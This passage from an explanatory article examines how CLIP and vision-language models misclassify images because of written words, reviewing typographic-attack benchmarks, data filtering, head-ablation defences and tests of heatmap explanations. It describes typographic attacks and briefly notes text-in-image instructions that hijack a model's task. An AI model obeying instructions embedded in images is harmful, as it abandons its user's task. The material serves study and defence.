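In their comparisons by mix rate, Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to match each classifier to a cue. Benoit and colleagues also assumed a perfect choice of classifier. Both sets of results therefore measure whether the set contained a good classifier, and a developer choosing with a few labels could do slightly worse. If neither classifier has learned the expressions, a developer with 16 labels can only pick the less bad one. Those labels also won't give a reliable estimate of its accuracy, because the images on which the classifiers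 disagree most aren't a random sample of the conflict images it will be used on.

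## Pretrained models that can read the words in an image

CLIP, a pretrained model, can sort the photographs in the smile collection without further training, so the perfect agreement between words and expressions in the collection has no effect on it. It can still misclassify a photograph of a smile with SAD written on it, because it can read the word.

### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a list of the same length. The similarity *s* of a picture and a sentence is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

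Each training step uses a batch of pictures from the web and the captions that came with them. The similarities between picture *i* and all the captions in the batch give a probability for each caption *j*:

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = exp(*κs<sub>ij</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*κs<sub>ik</sub>*).

The loss is the average of −log *p<sub>ii</sub>* plus the same quantity with pictures and captions swapped. The first term is small when each picture is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions. The scale factor *κ* is about 100 in the original CLIP.

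To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a sentence for each label, such as "a photo of a clock", and picks the label whose sentence is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. Small differences in similarity decide the result. If a picture's similarity to "taxi" is 0.02 higher than its similarity to "clock", the probabilities are 88% for "taxi" and 12% for "clock".

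When a picture contains words from its caption, a network can lower its training loss by reading them. Suppose a batch includes 50 book covers, each captioned with the book's title. A network that recognises only that a picture shows a book can give the right caption a probability of 1 in 50, for a loss of log 50 ≈ 3.9. Reading the titles can bring the loss close to zero.

### Web images that contain their own captions

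Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on nearly two billion pictures from LAION-2B, the collection used to train many of the open CLIP models known as OpenCLIP. About 55% of the pictures contained text, and in 61% of those, at least one word also appeared in the caption. (The figure in the paper's introduction is over 90%, but the paper's counts work out to 61%.) Across the whole collection, 15% of caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% if near matches are included to allow for recognition errors.

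*T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2023) reports a similar result from a much smaller sample of 500 LAION image-caption pairs, sorted by hand. About 40% of the images contained text related to the caption, and in about half of those, the text was the only part of the image that matched the caption.

Part of the reason is that LAION's makers used OpenAI's CLIP to choose the pairs, keeping only those with a similarity of at least about 0.28. CLIP could already read, so this filter favoured pictures that contained their own captions. When Lin and colleagues painted over all the text in the pictures that had some, average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas shaped like the text in other pictures reduced it only to 0.326. With *κ* = 100, the difference of 0.029 changes the odds between two captions by a factor of about 17.

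Another web collection, CC12M, was filtered using hand-written rules instead of CLIP. In CC12M, 37% of images contain text, and only 6% of caption words appear in the image. This is consistent with CLIP filtering making the problem worse, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

### Training on fewer of these images

To test how text in training images affects CLIP, Lin and colleagues trained new models on different subsets of LAION-2B and tested them on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on 12 million random image-caption pairs classified 36.0% of the test images correctly. Accuracy rose to 40.9% with 12 million pairs whose images had no text, and fell to 12.9% when every training image had text.

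The damage came mainly from captions that repeat the text in the image. In a smaller experiment with 3 million image-caption pairs, a ResNet-50 reached 20.4% accuracy after training on random pairs, and 19.3% when every image contained text but no caption shared a word with it. When every word of every caption appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2%, where guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

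They also trained a model on 107 million image-caption pairs with no text detected in the image, then measured how closely it matched a picture of a printed word to the same word as a caption. The average similarity was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for the original CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, so the filtered model had learned much less about reading. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% compared with 63.3% for the original CLIP. But the original was trained on about four times as many pairs, so we can't tell how much of this drop the filter caused.

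Removing every picture with text throws away many useful ones, such as a picture of a wine bottle with a "vintage" label. T-MARS, the method the other paper is named after, tries to keep these. It covers the text with the average colour of the surrounding pixels and measures how similar the covered picture is to the original caption. It then discards the least similar half of the collection and trains on the original versions of the rest.

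Maini and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this with artificial pairs. They started from 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs, added pairs of one type at a time, and fitted a line to the change in accuracy. The table combines the lines' slopes with the shares from their hand count. Only the signs and relative sizes of the slopes matter here.

| What matches the caption | Share of 500 LAION pairs | Slope of accuracy |
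|---|---|---|
| Picture; no text present | 46.7% | +0.23 |
| Picture; unrelated text present | 9.8% | +0.24 |
| Picture and text | 19.1% | +0.27 |
| Text only | 20.7% | −0.89 |
| Nothing | 3.7% | −0.80 |

A pair whose image matches the caption only through its text does as much harm as a pair with the wrong caption. On 64 million LAION pairs, T-MARS raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%, while removing every picture whose text overlapped with its caption raised it to 29.1%. But T-MARS is a crude filter. Of the 500 hand-sorted pairs, it removed 95 of the 103 that matched only through text, but also 76 of the 234 that had no text.

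These gains are in accuracy on ordinary images. A model trained on the filtered pairs may recognise objects better and still classify an image by a wrong word written on it, because T-MARS is designed to keep images whose text and objects both match the caption.

### Following a word that the task never included

Soon after OpenAI released CLIP, Goh and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that some single units in the model respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and writing. A label written on an object could therefore make CLIP name the label instead of the object. Symbols could also mislead CLIP, which classified a poodle covered in dollar signs as a "piggy bank". The researchers called these typographic attacks. OpenAI wrote at the time that it believed earlier systems did not have this weakness.

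A classifier trained from scratch on the smile collection has a different weakness, which depends on how lettering and labels are linked in its training photographs. The word TAXI isn't linked to a label there, so it affects the classifier only by chance, through the shape of its letters.

Overlaid text can mislead CLIP even when the task's data contains no link between the text and the labels. If "clock" and "taxi" are both labels, a note saying TAXI can make CLIP classify a clock as a taxi, even if nobody has ever photographed a clock with such a note. Cleaning the task's training images doesn't prevent this, because CLIP learned to read during pretraining. The risk also depends on the list of labels, since adding "taxi" can make a previously harmless word harmful.

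Ordinary validation doesn't reveal this weakness either. Validation photographs for a clock classifier probably contain little text, so a model that would label an image according to any word in it can still score 99%.

#### When a classifier inherits the text from CLIP

The two failures can combine if someone trains a new classifier on a pretrained model's output. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for this in several pretrained models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. They used BiLRP, an existing extension of layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs of images. It divides the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image, which can show which parts make a model treat the images as alike.

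One classifier used PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to label 2,597 older NIH radiographs, all without COVID, and 535 from a newer collection, some with COVID and some without. Its overall balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It classified all the NIH images correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the newer collection was only 75.2%, and it labelled 40% of the COVID-negative images there as positive. For two pairs of COVID images, the explanation traced the similarity to writing that appeared on both images in the pair.

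Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false positives to this text. That's plausible, but all the positive images came from the newer collection, so a model relying on any other feature specific to that collection would make the same errors. Two pairs of images can't show how many of the errors came from the text.

Their test on trucks isolates the text better. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's output to distinguish eight kinds of truck in ImageNet, and found that CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. When they inserted a logo into every picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other pretrained models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself for the same pair of pictures. Both had learned from images without captions, so their training did not reward matching written names to text.

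### Objects photographed next to the wrong word

The most systematic measurements come from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object. Nine people took the photographs with their phones, putting a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word beside each object. The dataset also has two edited versions of every photograph. In NoSCAM, a patch of the note's colour covers the word, and in SynthSCAM, the same word is added back in a printed font. Only SynthSCAM has overlaid text in the strict sense, since the handwritten notes were physically in the scene.

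Because the three versions show the same scene, the difference in accuracy measures the effect of the word, not of the note or the background. Each model chose between two labels, the object and the word. Random guessing would score 50%, so a lower score means the model usually chose the word.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type models. On average, a handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points and a printed one by 36. They also tested larger vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model so that people can ask questions about the picture. The table shows a selection of both types.

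| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (LAION-2B) | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
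| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Even the best model made about six times as many errors with a handwritten word as without one, though even then it misclassified only around 37 of 1,162 photographs. OpenAI's CLIP chose the word about two-thirds of the time. Larger notes reduced accuracy more than smaller ones.

The two-label test is limited because it always offers the misleading word as a possible answer, and a real list of labels often wouldn't contain it. In the Lemesle experiment with red words, labels changed much less often when the word wasn't on the list. The words in SCAM are also all English. But the high scores on the covered notes show that the objects were easy to recognise, so there is little doubt that the words caused the errors.

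### Does size or the image encoder explain it?

Among the 99 CLIP-type models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of parameters and accuracy on images containing a handwritten word. The training images matter more. A ViT-B/16 trained on an unfiltered pool of web images scored 88.7%, while one trained on image-text pairs from the same pool, filtered by CLIP similarity, scored 71.2%. We should expect this difference if such filters favour pictures that contain their own captions.

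The amount of training seems to matter as well. The full results include three models whose training data went through the CLIP filter:

| Training examples processed | Model | Word covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| 1 billion | ViT-B/16 | 98.5% | 71.2% |
| 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 99.5% | 57.6% |

The words hardly affected the least trained model, probably because it had barely learned to read. Anyone choosing among the three by accuracy on ordinary photographs would pick the one that most often labels an image with the wrong word written on it. The models also differ in size and in how finely they divide the picture, so training may not explain the whole decline.

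Patch size probably has a separate effect. A ViT-B/32 divides the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and a ViT-B/16 into patches of 16 × 16, and the smaller patches should make small letters easier to distinguish. The full results include six pairs of these models with matching training data, and in five of the pairs the ViT-B/16 did worse on the handwritten words.

For the larger vision-language models, the language model clearly affects accuracy. All the LLaVA models in the test use the same encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336 (the first row of the earlier table), but accuracy on the handwritten words was 58.4% for the 7B version and 84.9% for the 34B one. This may be because the encoder's output contains information about both the object and the word, and a better language model is better at using the part that the question is about.

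Here too, larger models did not always do better. The 12B version of Gemma 3 did worse than the 4B version, which scored 58.1%, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than a LLaVA model less than half its size.

Westerhoff and colleagues also tried to isolate the encoder's effect. They trained a 7B LLaVA model with an encoder that had scored 74.8% on the handwritten words by itself, compared with 33.9% for the usual one. The model with the new encoder got 45.5% right, and the original got 54.7%. The new model was also less accurate when the word was covered (89.7% against 97.2%), so the words caused a similar drop in both, 44 points in the new model and 42 in the original. This test used one small language model with no tuning and doesn't rule out an effect of the encoder, but it shows that switching to an encoder with a better score isn't enough to fix the problem.

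#### Work from 2026

The newest model in the SCAM results dates from May 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text still pulls CLIP encoders towards the meaning of the words, and that many large vision-language models contain such encoders. Its method locates the responsible parts of the encoder and adjusts them without retraining.

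When the researchers made this adjustment to the encoders of several recent vision-language models, the models became substantially better at answering questions about images with misleading text. This is evidence that the encoder matters, and it outweighs the contrary evidence from the LLaVA experiment because the adjustment leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Replacing the encoder requires retraining its connection to the language model, and LLaVA performed worse with the new encoder even on images without readable words.

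*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that when an image contains two legible layers of text, vision-language models read only one of them. A test that adds one word to each image therefore may not predict how a model handles an image with, say, both a caption and a watermark.

### Switching off the parts that read

If a small part of the encoder processes text, it may be possible to switch that part off. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) does this for OpenCLIP's vision transformers. These networks keep a list of numbers for each patch of the image and another list, the summary, which they compare with the captions. In every layer, several units called attention heads copy information from the patches into the summary.

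To find where in the network the reading happens, Hufe and colleagues wrote a wrong label on each picture in a set from ImageNet and trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the word from the summary after each layer. Information about the object builds up gradually through the network, while information about the word is scarce in the first half and then rises steeply. By the last layer, the classifier recovers the word more than 99% of the time.

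The method works as follows:

1. Add text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measure what share of each head's attention to the patches goes to the text.
2. Rank the heads by this share and switch them off one at a time, by setting their contribution to the summary to zero.
3. Keep a head switched off if this raises accuracy on pictures with wrong words. Otherwise, switch it back on.
4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row haven't helped.

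This switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model. The smallest model had 8 of its 144 heads switched off. The head that attends most to text in that model also responds to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the same heads probably process the overlaid text that occurs in real datasets.

The table gives accuracy on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with a wrong label written on them. The fourth column is for a much simpler defence, in which a program finds and blurs the text before the unchanged model receives the picture. The last column shows by how many percentage points Dyslexify reduced accuracy on a reading test, in which the model has to match a picture of a word to the right entry in a short list.

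| Model | Unchanged | Dyslexify | Text blurred | Loss in reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 30.5 |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 30.3 |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 12.2 |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 13.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 20.4 |

On ordinary pictures, all five models stayed within one point of their original accuracy. ViT-L's original accuracy was 79.8%, so Dyslexify recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to the wrong words. It also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three sets of photographs with sticky notes. These photographs are a fairer test because the method selected its heads using ImageNet pictures with printed words.

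The drawback is serious for anyone who needs the model to read. ViT-L's score on the reading test fell from about 66% to 35.5%, and Hufe and colleagues say their models are unsuitable for tasks that involve text.

Blurring did better than Dyslexify on every model in the table and barely affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. Its main disadvantage is that the text finder has to run on every new picture, whereas Dyslexify requires choosing the heads only once. Blurring presumably destroys legitimate text just as thoroughly, but a developer can turn it off for tasks that need reading.

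Hufe and colleagues also tested a medical model based on CLIP that classifies skin lesions. Misleading words on the pictures reduced its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. On another dataset, HAM10k, Dyslexify recovered only 5 of the 16 points lost.

The method protects only the summary, but LLaVA and similar models also use the lists for the individual patches, so the text can still reach the language model through those lists. The gains in the table may therefore not carry over to models that answer questions.

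### When following the text is right

The notes in SCAM are deliberately wrong, but most everyday labels are right, and sometimes they are the best evidence available. For example, salt and sugar look almost the same in identical jars, so a model that can't read the labels can't reliably tell them apart.

Training that discourages reading can also make a model worse at tasks that require it. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, on different sets of 3 million image-caption pairs from the web. On questions that require reading, it scored 19.1% when all its training pictures contained text, 15.4% with a random selection and 13.7% with no text. On general questions about photographs, the scores were 68.9%, 71.1% and 71.2%, respectively. Compared with the random selection, removing the text lowered the reading score by 1.7 points and raised the general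 score by only 0.1. More repetition in the captions didn't always improve reading, and the most extreme selections made BLIP worse at both kinds of question.

Whether a model should use a word in a photograph depends on the question. It needs the word to answer "What does the note say?" but not to answer "What is next to the note?" CLIP gives each label only one similarity score, which combines the influence of the object and the word. A vision-language model receives the question, so in principle it could use the word for one question and ignore it for the other. But telling it to ignore the word may not be enough. Westerhoff and colleagues added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, and the results hardly changed.

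Text in an image can give instructions as well as name objects. *QuISE* (2026) reviews attacks in which the model follows such instructions instead of doing the user's task. The user may want the model to read the text aloud or translate it, but not to obey it.

The words in SCAM include "no left turn". A driving system should follow those words on a road sign and ignore them on a sticky note, so it has to both read the text and recognise what the text is written on.

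## How to find out whether a classifier relies on text

The best test is to change only the text in an image and see whether the classifier's prediction changes. In this paired edit, both versions have the same face, background and lighting, so any change in the prediction must come from the text or a side effect of the editing. Comparing scores on different groups of images takes less work but rules out fewer explanations, and heatmaps rule out fewer still.

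### Paired edits

The table applies four edits to photographs that the smile classifier labels correctly.

| Edit | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Erase HAPPY from a smiling face | The word was helping | The face was enough, though a wrong word might still outweigh it |
| Paste HAPPY on an unsmiling face without text | The word outweighs the face, or it covers something important | No sign of reliance on the word in this image |
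| Swap HAPPY and SAD between two faces | The word outweighs the face | The face outweighs the word |
| Paste YPHAP in the same place and lettering as HAPPY | The layout, the letter shapes or the covering is enough | If HAPPY did change the answer, the order of the letters matters |

Erasing the text is the least sensitive of these tests. In the earlier two-feature example, a classifier that got every conflict image wrong still chose the correct label when the text was missing, so a developer who only erased words would have seen no change in the label.

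Swapping is better when both classes have text, because every image still has a word in the same place after the edit. Accuracy on the swapped images also estimates *A*<sub>conflict</sub>, an input to the formula that predicts accuracy at any mix rate.

Pasting can be summarised in one number. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for a cue that goes with class *j*:

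score = *P*(answer with the cue added is *j* | answer without it was not *j*).

For one of Adebayo and colleagues' models, the cue was the hospital tag "MGH", which they had added to the hand radiographs of children before puberty. If a model labels 500 untagged radiographs as older patients, and adding the tag changes 450 of those labels to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious above 0.85 and normal below 0.1. They chose these cut-offs to get two clearly different kinds of model for an experiment, not as safety limits, and a real classifier with a score of 0.4 has a serious problem.

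If there are only two labels, anything that damages the image can push the classifier's answer to *j*, because *j* is the only other label. To control for this, the developer should also paste a smear of the same size and colour as the text in the same place and subtract its effect from the score. DeGrave and colleagues made a similar comparison between swapping radiograph markers and swapping random patches.

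### Erasing without leaving a trace

When a caption is erased, the classifier may react to whatever replaces it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ImageNet pictures and had a ResNet-50 classify them. The network labelled a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Many answers changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of a picture was black, the network's answers were mostly unrelated to what the picture showed.

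When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each picture, the network's predictions became concentrated in a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". So if a developer investigating the carton watermark covers it with black and the network still predicts "carton", the black patch may be the reason.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), replacing pixels with their mean, or any other fixed value, does not necessarily remove information. The shape of the replaced area can also be informative, as with the blacked-out lungs. Routine image preparation can cause the same problem. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) attributes a shortcut to the step that removes everything but the brain from a scan.

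Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to retrain the ResNet with half the patches randomly removed, after which its predictions changed much less often. But this tests the retrained network, which may rely on text more or less than the original did. The second, which works only for vision transformers, was to leave out the unwanted patches. The network's prediction then usually stayed the same or was reasonable for what remained of the image.

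For other networks, the best option is probably to fill the erased caption area with a plausible background and run a control. For the control, the developer erases an area of the same size from a text-free part of the same picture and counts how often the answer changes. If erasing the caption changes 30% of answers and erasing a piece of wall changes 28%, the test gives little evidence about whether the classifier relies on the caption.

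### Two cheap checks

A developer can train a small new classifier on only the strip or corner that contains the text. If it predicts the labels well, that region contains a usable shortcut, though the original classifier might not use it. The region may also contain sky, skin or the edge of a scanner plate, so the developer should train a second classifier on a text-free strip of the same size for comparison.

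A more direct test is to run the original classifier on the text alone. The developer puts each caption on a plain background and checks whether the classifier still gives the label that goes with it. If it does, the text is enough to produce the label on its own, but the swap test is needed to show whether the text would override a real picture. If it doesn't, the result means little, because a plain background is so unusual.

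The other check uses a text detector to sort the validation images into those with text and those without. Comparing accuracy on the two groups is not enough, because it can be the same on both even when the classifier relies on text. Suppose a collection has 1,000 dogs and 1,000 cats, with a watermark on 800 dogs and 200 cats, and a classifier answers "dog" whenever it detects the watermark and "cat" otherwise. It gets 800 of the 1,000 watermarked images right and 800 of the 1,000 unwatermarked ones, so its accuracy is 80% on both groups.

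Splitting the same images by label as well reveals the problem immediately:

| | Watermark | No watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100% | 0% |
| Cats | 0% | 100% |

A less extreme version of this pattern is a good reason to run paired edits, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on text. The unmarked dogs may come from a different website with darker or blurrier photographs. Text detectors also miss faint watermarks and tiny tags, so images containing them end up in the "no text" column. When text and class are completely correlated, the two most useful cells of the table are empty.

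### How heatmaps work

A heatmap, or attribution map, gives each pixel a number for how important it is to one of the classifier's possible answers. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score for that answer would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients averages them over steps between a blank picture, usually black, and the original, then multiplies each pixel's average by its difference from the blank.

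Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which exposed the horse tag, instead works backwards from the score. If *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer, unit *i* receives the relevance

*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*z<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *z<sub>kj</sub>*) *R<sub>j</sub>*.

If a unit has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, it passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score.

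A third group of methods, of which LIME is the best known, covers parts of the image and records how the classifier's output changes. Black patches cause the same problem here as they do when erasing text. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on a ResNet-50 with eight filler colours, and the regions it ranked highest agreed between colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would.

### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

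Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one at a time, and a few innocent ones don't establish that a model always avoids the text, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out. SpRAy, the method that sorted the horse pictures into four strategies, does the first pass automatically. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Make an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
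2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size and shape.
3. Build a graph in which each heatmap is a point with strong links to similar heatmaps, and split the graph into groups with few strong links between them. This is called spectral clustering.
4. Look at the graph's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that describes how well it separates. A large jump after the fourth smallest, say, suggests four distinct groups.
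5. Have a person inspect each group.

Developers can also use the eigenvalues to decide which classes to inspect first. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* ranks classes by the size of the jump in their eigenvalues.

SpRAy's best result is perhaps the cue it found in aeroplane images, since people had already found the horse tag by eye. The deep network in the same study accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane heatmaps concentrated on the padding, which the researchers had missed when they went through the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. They then confirmed the cue with a paired edit, in which changing the padding strongly changed the network's output.

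SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, which works well for a tag that is always at the bottom left. A watermark that moves between corners would probably produce a separate group for each corner, according to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. The method in that paper instead divides each picture into named parts and averages the heatmap within each part. On zebra pictures with a watermark in a random corner, the average heatmap value was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. The drawback is that someone has to include "watermark" in the list of parts, or the segmentation program has to find it on its own.

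*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also objects to judging heatmaps image by image, and adds that people can't always see the cue a classifier relies on. Text is an easier case because people can usually recognise it if they look at the right spot.

### Can an explanation reveal an unknown cue?

Adebayo and colleagues tested this by planting cues in hand radiographs sorted by bone age, knee radiographs and photographs of dog breeds. The cues were a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For each cue, they used the spurious score to confirm that a spurious model relied on it and a normal model didn't. They then compared heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

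The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged images resembled an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high number is a success for the spurious models but a false alarm for the normal ones.

| Method | Bone age, spurious | Bone age, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
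| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlight the tag whether or not the model relies on it. On dogs, their results for the two kinds of model are nearly indistinguishable, and the plain gradient highlights the tag slightly more for the normal model. Reliance on blurred backgrounds is even harder to detect, and none of the methods reveals it reliably.

To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' heatmaps on untagged images. They conclude that the heatmaps give no useful warning. Their numbers do little to support this, because the heatmaps did differ. On hand radiographs, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods. The conclusion still seems right, since two normal models might differ just as much and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

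They also tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected reliance on the tag when the user thought to test for it, and raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on an answer, and they also helped only if the user chose a test image with the tag.

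Two hundred people then rated dog-breed models from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy), with or without a warning about possible spurious cues. About half had trained a machine learning model. The table gives the median ratings for the models that relied on a cue.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
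| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty models. The explanations made people more cautious, but not always about the right models. People who used influence functions gave the normal models a 3 as well. SmoothGrad users gave the normal models a 4, so they may have noticed some difference between the normal and faulty models.

Many developers face an easier test than this. Text that came with a collection is usually in the validation images too, so a developer who makes heatmaps of ordinary validation images will include some with the tag, as Bach and colleagues did without knowing that it existed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues. But its method compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models, and a developer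 with one suspect model has no non-spurious model to compare it with.

### Salience or usefulness?

The false alarms raise the possibility that heatmaps highlight text because it stands out, regardless of what the model learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a controlled experiment on this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the collection:

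- In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, a logo with a line of text.
- In the balanced version, 50% of each had it.
- In the third version, no image had it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each of the three versions, using five random splits and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three. The table gives the AUC.

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
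|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row use the watermark as a shortcut. Those in the second row had learned to cope with the watermark, and their scores hardly depend on it. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the watermark should be much more prominent in heatmaps for the first group than for the second.

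Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and produced heatmaps with five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. They ignored plus and minus signs and calculated the relative importance of the watermark area:

RIW = average importance of a pixel in the watermark area / average importance of a pixel in the whole image.

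RIW was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whichever version of the collection the network had trained on. The next table shows the percentage of the variation in RIW that each factor explains (*R*² × 100). The last two columns exclude the networks trained without watermarks.

| Method | Watermark in the image | Training version | Watermark in the image (confounded and balanced only) | Confounded or balanced training |
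|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 31 | 61 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 11 | 70 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 10 | 68 | 2 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 8 | 70 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 15 | 67 | 3 |

Whether the watermark had been useful in training explains at most 3% of the variation. Much of the larger effect in the third column comes from the networks trained on images without watermarks, which gave the watermark the most importance. For comparison, the experimenters applied a simple edge-detecting filter, which involves no network. The presence of the watermark explained 39% of the variation in the filter's output and 51% in the raw pixel values.

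They then inverted the colour encoding, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The pictures were the same, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered its relative importance in all three versions. The same happened with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. With deconvolution and LRP-αβ, adding the watermark still raised its relative importance.

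Integrated gradients can understate how much a classifier relies on black text. The method multiplies by each pixel's difference from a blank image, so when the blank image is all zeros, a pixel with the value 0 gets no importance even if the classifier's answer depends on it. In the usual encoding, 0 is black, so the method favors white text on a dark photograph over black text.

A second study, of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole images instead. The AUC of a network that had learned to use brightness fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when brightness was no longer correlated with the class. Yet for every method except deconvolution, the importance assigned to the lightness channel depended mainly on the brightness of the test image, whether or not brightness had been useful in training.

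#### How far the result goes

Clark and colleagues conclude that salience dominates and that earlier successes with heatmaps need re-examination. The comparison between the confounded and balanced networks is good evidence for this. The high RIW of the networks trained without watermarks is weaker evidence, because adding an unfamiliar watermark to half the images of each class lowered their AUC from 0.898 to 0.871. The heatmaps may have correctly shown that the watermark influenced these answers, even though the networks had learned no link between it and dogs.

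The 3% also slightly understates the effect of training, because the presence of the watermark already explained 70% of the variation, leaving at most 30% for anything else. Ignoring the signs may also have discarded useful information, since a confounded network should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog" in particular. Clark and colleagues used one type of network with default settings, and their shortcut was moderate. Their network had an AUC of 0.79 on the balanced test, while one that relied on the watermark alone would have had an AUC of 0.5.

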